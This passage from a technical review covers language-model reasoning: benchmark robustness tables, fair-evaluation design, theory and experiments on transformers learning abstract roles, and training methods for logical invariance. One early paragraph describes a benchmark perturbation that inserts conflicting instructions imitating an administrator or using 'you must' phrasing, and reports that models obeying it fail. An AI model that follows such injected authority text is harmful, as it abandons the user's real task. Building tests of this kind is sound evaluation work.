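|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals (plain accuracy) | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Rewording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Typing errors | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Formatting | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
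| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Extra background | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |
| Unanswerable | 69.5% | 66.2% | 70.9% | 76.8% |

Rewording had little effect on any of the models. Irrelevant sentences barely affected o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 21 points. Phi-4-mini, the weakest model on the original problems, also showed no drop, so overall ability doesn't explain the difference.

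Golsefid also reports a collapse point, the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's score on the original problems. Neither o4-mini nor Gemini 2.5 Flash reached it under any of the first five changes in the table. GPT-4o-mini reached it at the first level of irrelevant sentences, and Phi-4-mini at the second level of typing errors.

Conflicting instructions lowered every model's score, but the drop is weak evidence of poor arithmetic. At the higher levels, the added text uses phrases such as "you must" or imitates a message from an administrator. A model that obeys this text may be able to solve the problem but choose the wrong instructions to follow.

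Accuracy across all seven changes fell sharply at level five. For o4-mini, it was 65%, compared with 98% on the original problems. Most of the fall comes from unanswerable problems, where each level is a different type of fault and level five is an impossible premise. The three larger models identified the impossibility in only 7% to 8% of cases, although all four models identified missing information in at least 92%. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have led them to calculate one anyway. The sharp fall therefore reflects a weakness with this type of false premise, not a general limit on how much change the models can handle.

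### Designing a fairer comparison

A fair test needs variants that are as hard as the originals. For arithmetic, this means drawing numbers from ranges that include the original values and matching the number of digits and carries. Test makers can also let the model run its calculations as code, to separate choosing the operations from carrying them out. To check whether the difficulty matches, they can run the test on models trained before the benchmark existed. These models can't have memorised it, so if they also do worse on the variants, the variants are probably harder.

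Someone also has to check the answers against the text the model will read, since a program that computes the right answer can't detect an ambiguous sentence. The checkers shouldn't know which problems the models failed, because removing only the variants that models fail would hide a real drop in accuracy, and keeping mainly those would create a false one. They should also apply the same standard to the original problems.

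The analysis should compare each variant with its own original, which requires researchers to publish the result for every problem. Ivanova and colleagues had to work from averages, so they couldn't make this paired comparison. Researchers should also sample several answers to each original as well as each variant, which helps separate the effect of the change from the model's randomness. But repeated samples can't replace additional templates. Doubling the number of templates reduces the margin of error by about 29%, far more than adding variants to the same 100 templates does.

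The originals should also be hard enough to leave room for improvement. GPT-4o scored 95% on both the original problems and the standard variants, so a difference in its ability to solve the two sets might have been hidden. When the problems had two more clauses, its accuracy fell to 88%. The usual error bars are also unreliable for scores near the ceiling. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that these error bars are too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred problems. For a model that solves 98 of 100 problems, the standard formula gives a range of 95.3% to 100.7%, which includes impossible values. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, gives 93.0% to 99.4%. A model with that score could lose several points on a set of variants without any real change in its ability.

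## How a network learns to treat names as placeholders

To give the same answer when the names in a problem change, a network has to treat names as placeholders, including names that weren't in its training data. Işık and Li designed a network that does this by construction, but most language models have to learn it from examples. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically the conditions under which transformers can learn it.

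### Template tasks

A template is a string that can contain ordinary symbols and wildcards, which are slots for other symbols. A program turns a template into a problem by replacing each wildcard with a symbol, using the same symbol everywhere that wildcard appears. Different wildcards get different symbols, and none of these may already appear in the template. For example, if Greek letters are wildcards, the template ααβST can produce QQRST. It can't produce QQQST, because α and β would both be Q, or QQSST, because β would be S, which is already in the template.

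The label depends only on the template. In the same/different task, strings from the template αα have the label +1 and strings from αβ have the label −1. The network trains on some symbols and is then tested on others:

| | Strings | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Training | AA, BB | +1 |
| Training | AB, BA | −1 |
| Test | CC | +1 |
| Test | CD | −1 |

A network that has learned to check whether the two symbols match will get both test strings right, while one that has only stored the training strings has no basis for an answer.

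Short programs and word problems can fit the same scheme. For example, "α = 1; β = −1; print(α)" has the label +1 whatever the two variables are called, and "If α gives β 5 γ, how many γ does β have?" has the label 5.

### Why fully connected networks fail

In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer sends its output to every unit in the next. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that such a network can't reliably solve these tasks for unseen symbols, however much data it trains on. Their proof assumes the network starts with random weights, the templates contain only wildcards and the input is one-hot. One-hot input has a separate number for each symbol at each position, set to 1 if the symbol is there and 0 if it isn't.

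If C and D never occur in training, their inputs are always 0, so training never adjusts the weights attached to them from their random starting values. Averaged over all possible starting values, the network's output must therefore be the same number, a, for CC and CD. The expected squared error is at least (a − 1)² on CC and (a + 1)² on CD. One of these is always 1 or more, which is no better than the error of a network that always outputs 0.

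Suitable weights exist, but training doesn't find them. BERT failed on resampled problems for a similar reason, since it had the capacity for forward chaining but didn't learn it.

The result also depends on how the network receives its symbols. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, represent each symbol by a fixed list of random numbers instead. All symbols then use the same inputs, so weights adjusted for A and B also affect C. They show that four hidden units are enough for a good solution. Let s₁ be the sum of the numbers for the first symbol and s₂ the sum for the second. The network computes

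|s₁ + s₂| − r|s₁ − s₂|

and answers "same" if the result is positive. For identical symbols the subtracted part is zero, so the answer is right. For different symbols, it is right with probability (2/π) arctan r, which is 94% when r is 10 and over 99% when r is 100.

Training can find solutions of this kind. Networks whose internal representations changed substantially during training learned the task from only a few symbols and then handled new ones, while those whose representations barely changed needed far more symbols. Fully connected networks can therefore learn sameness, but they need an input format that lets them apply what they learn about one symbol to another.

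### Why varied names matter as well as more examples

Transformers can succeed where the one-hot network fails. For a sufficiently wide transformer with one layer, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that on any string that matches one of the templates, including strings of unseen symbols,

|output − correct label| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ).

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the risk of failure we are willing to accept. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn). The constants C and c depend on the task and the network's settings.

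The diversity ρ measures how varied the names are. It equals 1 divided by the probability that the most likely symbol replaces a wildcard in a training example. If a program fills two wildcards at random from m symbols, each symbol has a probability of 2/m, so ρ is m/2.

| Number of symbols | ρ | √(1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.014 |

More examples shrink only the part of the bound that contains n. With 100 symbols, the bound can't fall below 0.14C even with unlimited examples. The true error could be lower, since the bound is only an upper limit. But the proof guarantees an arbitrarily small error only if the names also become more varied.

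The proof also suggests why. The network it describes predicts by comparing a new string with all the training strings. CC shares no symbols with AA, but the two are about equally similar to most other training strings, so CC gets roughly the average label of the strings from AA's template. If the names vary enough, most pairs of training strings share no symbols, so their similarity depends only on their templates. But if the same few names recur, many strings resemble each other just because they share a name, which obscures the template.

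A one-hot fully connected network can't use this method because its measure of similarity only counts the positions where two strings have the same symbol. CC has no matches with AA or AB, so by this measure it is equally similar to both.

A transformer's attention mechanism also compares the symbols within a string. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the one-hot codes for the symbols at each position. The product XXᵀ has a 1 wherever two positions hold the same symbol and a 0 everywhere else. For AA and CC, both rows of XXᵀ are (1, 1), while for AB and CD the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Renaming the symbols never changes XXᵀ, so a network that used only XXᵀ would satisfy the invariance condition for these labels.

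### Two repairs with one parameter each

A standard transformer can learn to use XXᵀ, but it needs a lot of data even for simple template tasks. Each attention head scores how strongly to connect two positions by computing XW_KW_QᵀXᵀ, where W_K and W_Q are learned matrices. Boix-Adserà and colleagues replace W_KW_Qᵀ with W_KW_Qᵀ + aI, where I is the identity matrix and a is one trainable number. This adds aXXᵀ to the head's scores, so the network can increase its use of matching symbols by adjusting a. On several template tasks, the change reduced the data needed by about a factor of ten.

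Standard transformers have a more serious problem when the answer is itself a symbol. In the simplest case, the network has to copy its input. It trains on A, B and C, each labeled with itself, and is then tested on whether it answers D when given D. The researchers prove that if the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent symbols inside the network) are very long, training at first doesn't reduce the error on D.

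This happens because the network learns to copy each symbol separately. In a space with many dimensions, D's embedding is almost at right angles to those of A, B and C, so what the network learns about them hardly affects D. The proof covers only the start of training in an attention-only network, but in experiments copying also got worse as the embeddings gained dimensions.

The fix is to add bI to W_VW_Oᵀ, another product of learned matrices, which determines what an attention head passes on. The added term multiplies any embedding by b, so if training on A, B and C increases b, the network also gets better at copying D.

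The researchers added both numbers to every attention head of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it on Wikipedia text. This added 288 parameters to the model's 117 million. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small dataset and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. Ordinary training may produce something similar. Some heads in the published GPT-2 already have a pattern that resembles the added aI, and that model learned a template task better than an untrained copy did.

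The theorem describes a network that is still far from a frontier model. It is infinitely wide and has one layer, and training adjusts only the final weights and leaves the rest random. Experiments confirmed that training only the final weights can work, but it took more examples and more passes through the data than training the whole network. The theorem gives no value for C, so it can't be used to calculate how much data would be enough for a particular task.

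The theorem covers only new names in templates that the network has trained on, not longer proofs or new combinations of rules. The input to a frontier model also rarely contains a truly new symbol, because an invented word such as "wumpus" usually breaks into tokens that occurred many times in training. The theorem shows that a transformer can learn to ignore names and what kind of data makes this easier, but determining whether a particular language model has learned this requires other evidence, such as experiments on its internal activations.

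### How Llama 3 represents roles

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of symbolic mechanisms in Llama 3 70B. They gave the model two examples of a pattern and asked it to complete a third. Given "mot ler mot, sab gid sab, fep zul", it should answer "fep", because the pattern is ABA. For an ABB pattern, it should repeat the second word instead. The researchers chose the tokens at random so that associations between words would not help. The model was right 95% of the time.

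They identified three kinds of attention head that work in sequence:

- **Symbol abstraction heads** work out which role a word has, such as A or B, from the words it matches.
- **Symbolic induction heads** predict the role that comes next.
- **Retrieval heads** find the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

To test this account, the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another. For example, the first could be the prompt above and the second "ler mot mot, gid sab sab, zul fep", which follows the pattern ABB. The correct answer to both is "fep". The third word of each completed example is also the same in both prompts, but its role is A in the first prompt and B in the second. When the researchers copied the output of the symbol abstraction heads at these third words from the second prompt into the first, the model's output shifted towards "zul".

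"Zul" isn't the correct answer to either prompt, so the heads can't simply have passed on a stored answer. It is the second word of the unfinished example in the first prompt, the word the model should choose if the copied activations carry the role B. When the researchers then disabled the most important heads of each of the three kinds, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they disabled the least important heads in the same layers instead, they had to disable almost all of them to get the same effect.

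This is good evidence that the model uses roles on this task. But the task is very simple, and the experiments that moved activations used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. The roles also weren't fully abstract, because the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this remaining information could help explain content effects, much as heads that encode beliefs can interfere with the circuit for syllogisms.

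Models also must track which facts belong to which name. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes one way they do this. The model attaches a pointer to a name, then follows that pointer to the answer when a question mentions the name.

### What makes a network learn roles

Li and Webb (*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, 2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of pattern to find out which training data lead a network to use roles. Most were transformers the size of GPT-2. At the third word of the example, they subtracted the average activation for one role and added the average for the other. The flip rate is how often the network then gave the answer the other pattern requires. They measured this rate when a network first reached 95% accuracy, or at the end of training if it never did.

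| What varied | Less diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different tokens | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Number of patterns | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens that only ever had one role | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |

These results agree with the theorem's emphasis on varied names, but two of the rows are weak evidence. The networks trained on 200 examples never learned to solve new problems, so their low flip rate is little help in understanding how a successful network works. The ten patterns were also longer than the two patterns (five tokens rather than three), so length may explain part of the effect.

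All these networks solved ordinary test problems almost perfectly, so the last row is more informative. When Li and Webb swapped the tokens' roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed if each token had only ever had one role in training. They had learned each token's role as a shortcut. Networks with larger vocabularies passed the swapped test even after training on tokens with fixed roles.

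Longer training also helped. With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply long after the networks had begun to answer correctly. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes a similar delay in a transformer that had to trace a variable's value through a chain of assignments. The transformer's accuracy rose from 56% to 99% between training steps 34,000 and 105,400. After that, it could handle chains of every length tested and ignore irrelevant assignments. A network can therefore learn a shortcut first and a general method later, so a test during training may not predict how the finished model will behave.

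Li and Webb also found a flip rate of 100% in fully connected networks, which have no attention mechanism. This doesn't contradict the theorem about unseen symbols, because the networks learned one embedding per token and used it at every position, and all the test tokens had appeared in training. The transformer learned the task in about half as many steps, but its architecture wasn't essential with familiar tokens and varied data.

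These small networks only partly reproduced the mechanism in Llama 3. They developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds, and they applied the pattern differently. The results show that varied data can lead a network to use roles, but they don't show how much variety a large language model needs.

### Training on transformed proofs

If varied names help a network learn the form of an argument, adding variety to its training proofs should improve its reasoning. Xia, Atrey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?*, using formal proofs in a logic whose only connective is "implies". The model receives assumptions and a goal, and must write a proof that a program can check line by line.

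Their method, template transformation, replaces each variable throughout a proof with a randomly chosen formula. Suppose the original proof derives p → r from p → q and q → r. Replacing p with y₁ → y₂, q with y₁, and r with y₂ → y₁ gives

- **Assumptions:** (y₁ → y₂) → y₁ and y₁ → (y₂ → y₁)
- **Goal:** (y₁ → y₂) → (y₂ → y₁)

The formulas look quite different, but the same steps in the same order still prove the goal. Unlike renaming, this method may replace two variables with the same formula, which can make an invalid inference valid. For example, q doesn't follow from p, but if y replaces both, the conclusion is the same as the assumption. But valid proofs always stay valid, and the training set contained only valid proofs.

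The researchers fine-tuned two Llama 3 models on 9,000 proofs. In one version of the training, they transformed each proof with 70% probability each time it was used.

| Model | Depth 7 | Depth 10 | Depth 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, original proofs only | 78% | 40% | 28% |
| 8 billion parameters, with transformation | 98% | 66% | 32% |
| 1 billion parameters, original proofs only | 52% | 30% | 2% |
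| 1 billion parameters, with transformation | 54% | 30% | 4% |
| GPT-4o with worked examples, not fine-tuned | 67% | 48% | 26% |

The larger model improved by 20 points at depth 7 and 26 at depth 10. With 50 test problems at each depth, these gains are probably too large to be chance. However, the problems came from only a few proof trees, so they weren't fully independent. The 4-point gain at depth 13 amounts to only two problems. The smaller model hardly improved at any of these depths.

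Both models improved more clearly on wider problems, in which longer formulas replaced simple variables. With transformation, the smaller model did about as well as the larger one on the widest problems. However, the models had practised on similar formulas during training. The result shows that they could learn to apply a proof to complicated formulas, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could find new proofs. Accuracy on wide problems fell sharply when the researchers raised the probability of transformation above 70%.

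### Learning from examples of the same inference

Training can also vary the task itself. In meta-learning, a model practises learning from a few examples so that it can learn from new ones. *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (Bertolazzi, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) applies this to syllogisms whose terms are invented words. The model again has to select exactly the premises that a conclusion needs.

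Each training problem for the meta-learning models came with three solved examples that used the same premises and the same type of inference as the question. The comparison models trained on the same problems without the examples. They saw one problem at a time instead of several, so they made more passes through the data. Both groups saw equally varied names, so the experiment tests the effect of the added examples, not of renaming.

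Meta-learning raised accuracy on new sets of premises from 85.6% to 93.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 95.8% to 98.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model. With solved examples in the prompt but no fine-tuning, o3-mini scored 88.5% and GPT-4o scored 39.8%.

The researchers also left the five longest or the five shortest inferences of each type out of training and tested the models on them. Length is the number of "all a are b" premises that an inference needs. The solved examples in the test had either lengths seen in training (familiar) or the same range of lengths as the question (matching).

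| Model | Test inferences | Without meta-learning | Meta-learning, familiar examples | Meta-learning, matching examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Longer | 63.5% | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| 3B | Longer | 76.8% | 87.6% | 95.9% |
| 7B | Longer | 80.8% | 90.0% | 96.8% |
| 1.5B | Shorter | 56.7% | 70.9% | 71.1% |
| 3B | Shorter | 71.9% | 77.2% | 78.5% |
| 7B | Shorter | 71.1% | 76.2% | 83.4% |

Meta-learning helped in every case, but shorter inferences were still harder than longer ones. As in the experiments by Vargas Guzmán and colleagues, the errors suggest that models partly learn how long an answer should be. When the 7-billion-parameter model got longer inferences wrong, it usually left out a premise that the proof needed. On shorter inferences, between 28% and 43% of errors contained all the right premises plus unnecessary ones.

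Part of the advantage probably comes from the solved examples in the test, which always used the same type of inference as the question and so showed the model which kind of argument to look for. Bertolazzi and colleagues also tested the comparison models with and without such examples and reported the better result, but those models hadn't been trained to use them. In ordinary use, someone would have to know the type of inference before choosing the examples. The results are better evidence that small models can learn to follow a demonstrated form than that they can recognise the right form unaided.

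### Training for logical invariance

A model can treat names as placeholders and still fail when the rules are rewritten in an equivalent form. Liu and colleagues found that the models they tested changed 21.1% to 37.5% of their answers after this change. Explaining the equivalences in the prompt helped little, so they developed a training method called LoGIST, which they published in October 2026.

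LoGIST gives the model a summary of each problem that doesn't depend on how the rules are phrased. The summary begins as a decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in True or False. For the rule "if Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore", the first question is whether Fae is a cat. If not, the rule is true. If so, the next question is whether Fae is a carnivore, and the rule is true only if the answer is yes. The contrapositive produces the same diagram, as does any other equivalent formula, provided that the questions come in a fixed order and the program merges identical parts and removes questions that make no difference.

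The method has three stages:

1. A program turns the formal version of a problem into a diagram.
2. A small network, called the encoder, converts the diagram into a list of numbers. Its training rewards it for giving similar numbers to diagrams with the same structure and different numbers to the rest.
3. Extra attention layers let the language model use these numbers as it processes the problem.

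The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B on 1,500 problems that contained only ordinary "if-then" rules. They then tested both models on 900 new problems and four rewritten versions of each. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B with and without LoGIST. "Rewritten" in the table means the version that mixes several equivalences. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning.

| Training | Answers that changed | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten |
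|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 19.0% → 15.8% | 68.3% → 69.3% | 63.5% → 65.1% |
| PPO | 30.6% → 13.9% | 71.0% → 70.8% | 61.8% → 64.2% |
| GRPO | 37.1% → 16.6% | 70.2% → 73.0% | 62.7% → 66.8% |

With both forms of reinforcement learning, LoGIST cut the share of changed answers by more than half, but accuracy improved much less. With GRPO and LoGIST, the model was wrong on 33.2% of the rewritten problems but changed only 16.6% of its answers, so it gave the same wrong answer to both versions of at least 16.6% of the problems.

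The gains extended to forms of rules that the training had left out. Accuracy rose by 1.3 to 5.5 points in all 24 comparisons (two models, three training methods and four kinds of rewriting). Many of these gains are small for a test of 900 problems, and the comparisons share the same problems, but gains this consistent are unlikely to be chance. Accuracy on the original problems changed less, and fell slightly in two of six cases.

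However, the language model didn't have to learn the equivalences itself. A rewritten problem has the same diagram as the original, so the program had already removed the difference in form before the encoder received the problem.

Access to the diagram alone doesn't explain the gains. When Liu and colleagues described the diagram in the prompt instead, accuracy on the mixed rewrites rose by only 0.4 points after fine-tuning, and the share of changed answers rose from 19.0% to 21.3%. The encoder's version was easier for the model to use. The encoder also helped on FOLIO, a set of reasoning problems written by experts, where Llama 3.1 8B improved from 60.6% to 64.5% with PPO and from 62.1% to 65.0% with GRPO. The researchers had trained the encoder only on problems they generated themselves, so at least some of what it learned applied to problems from another source.
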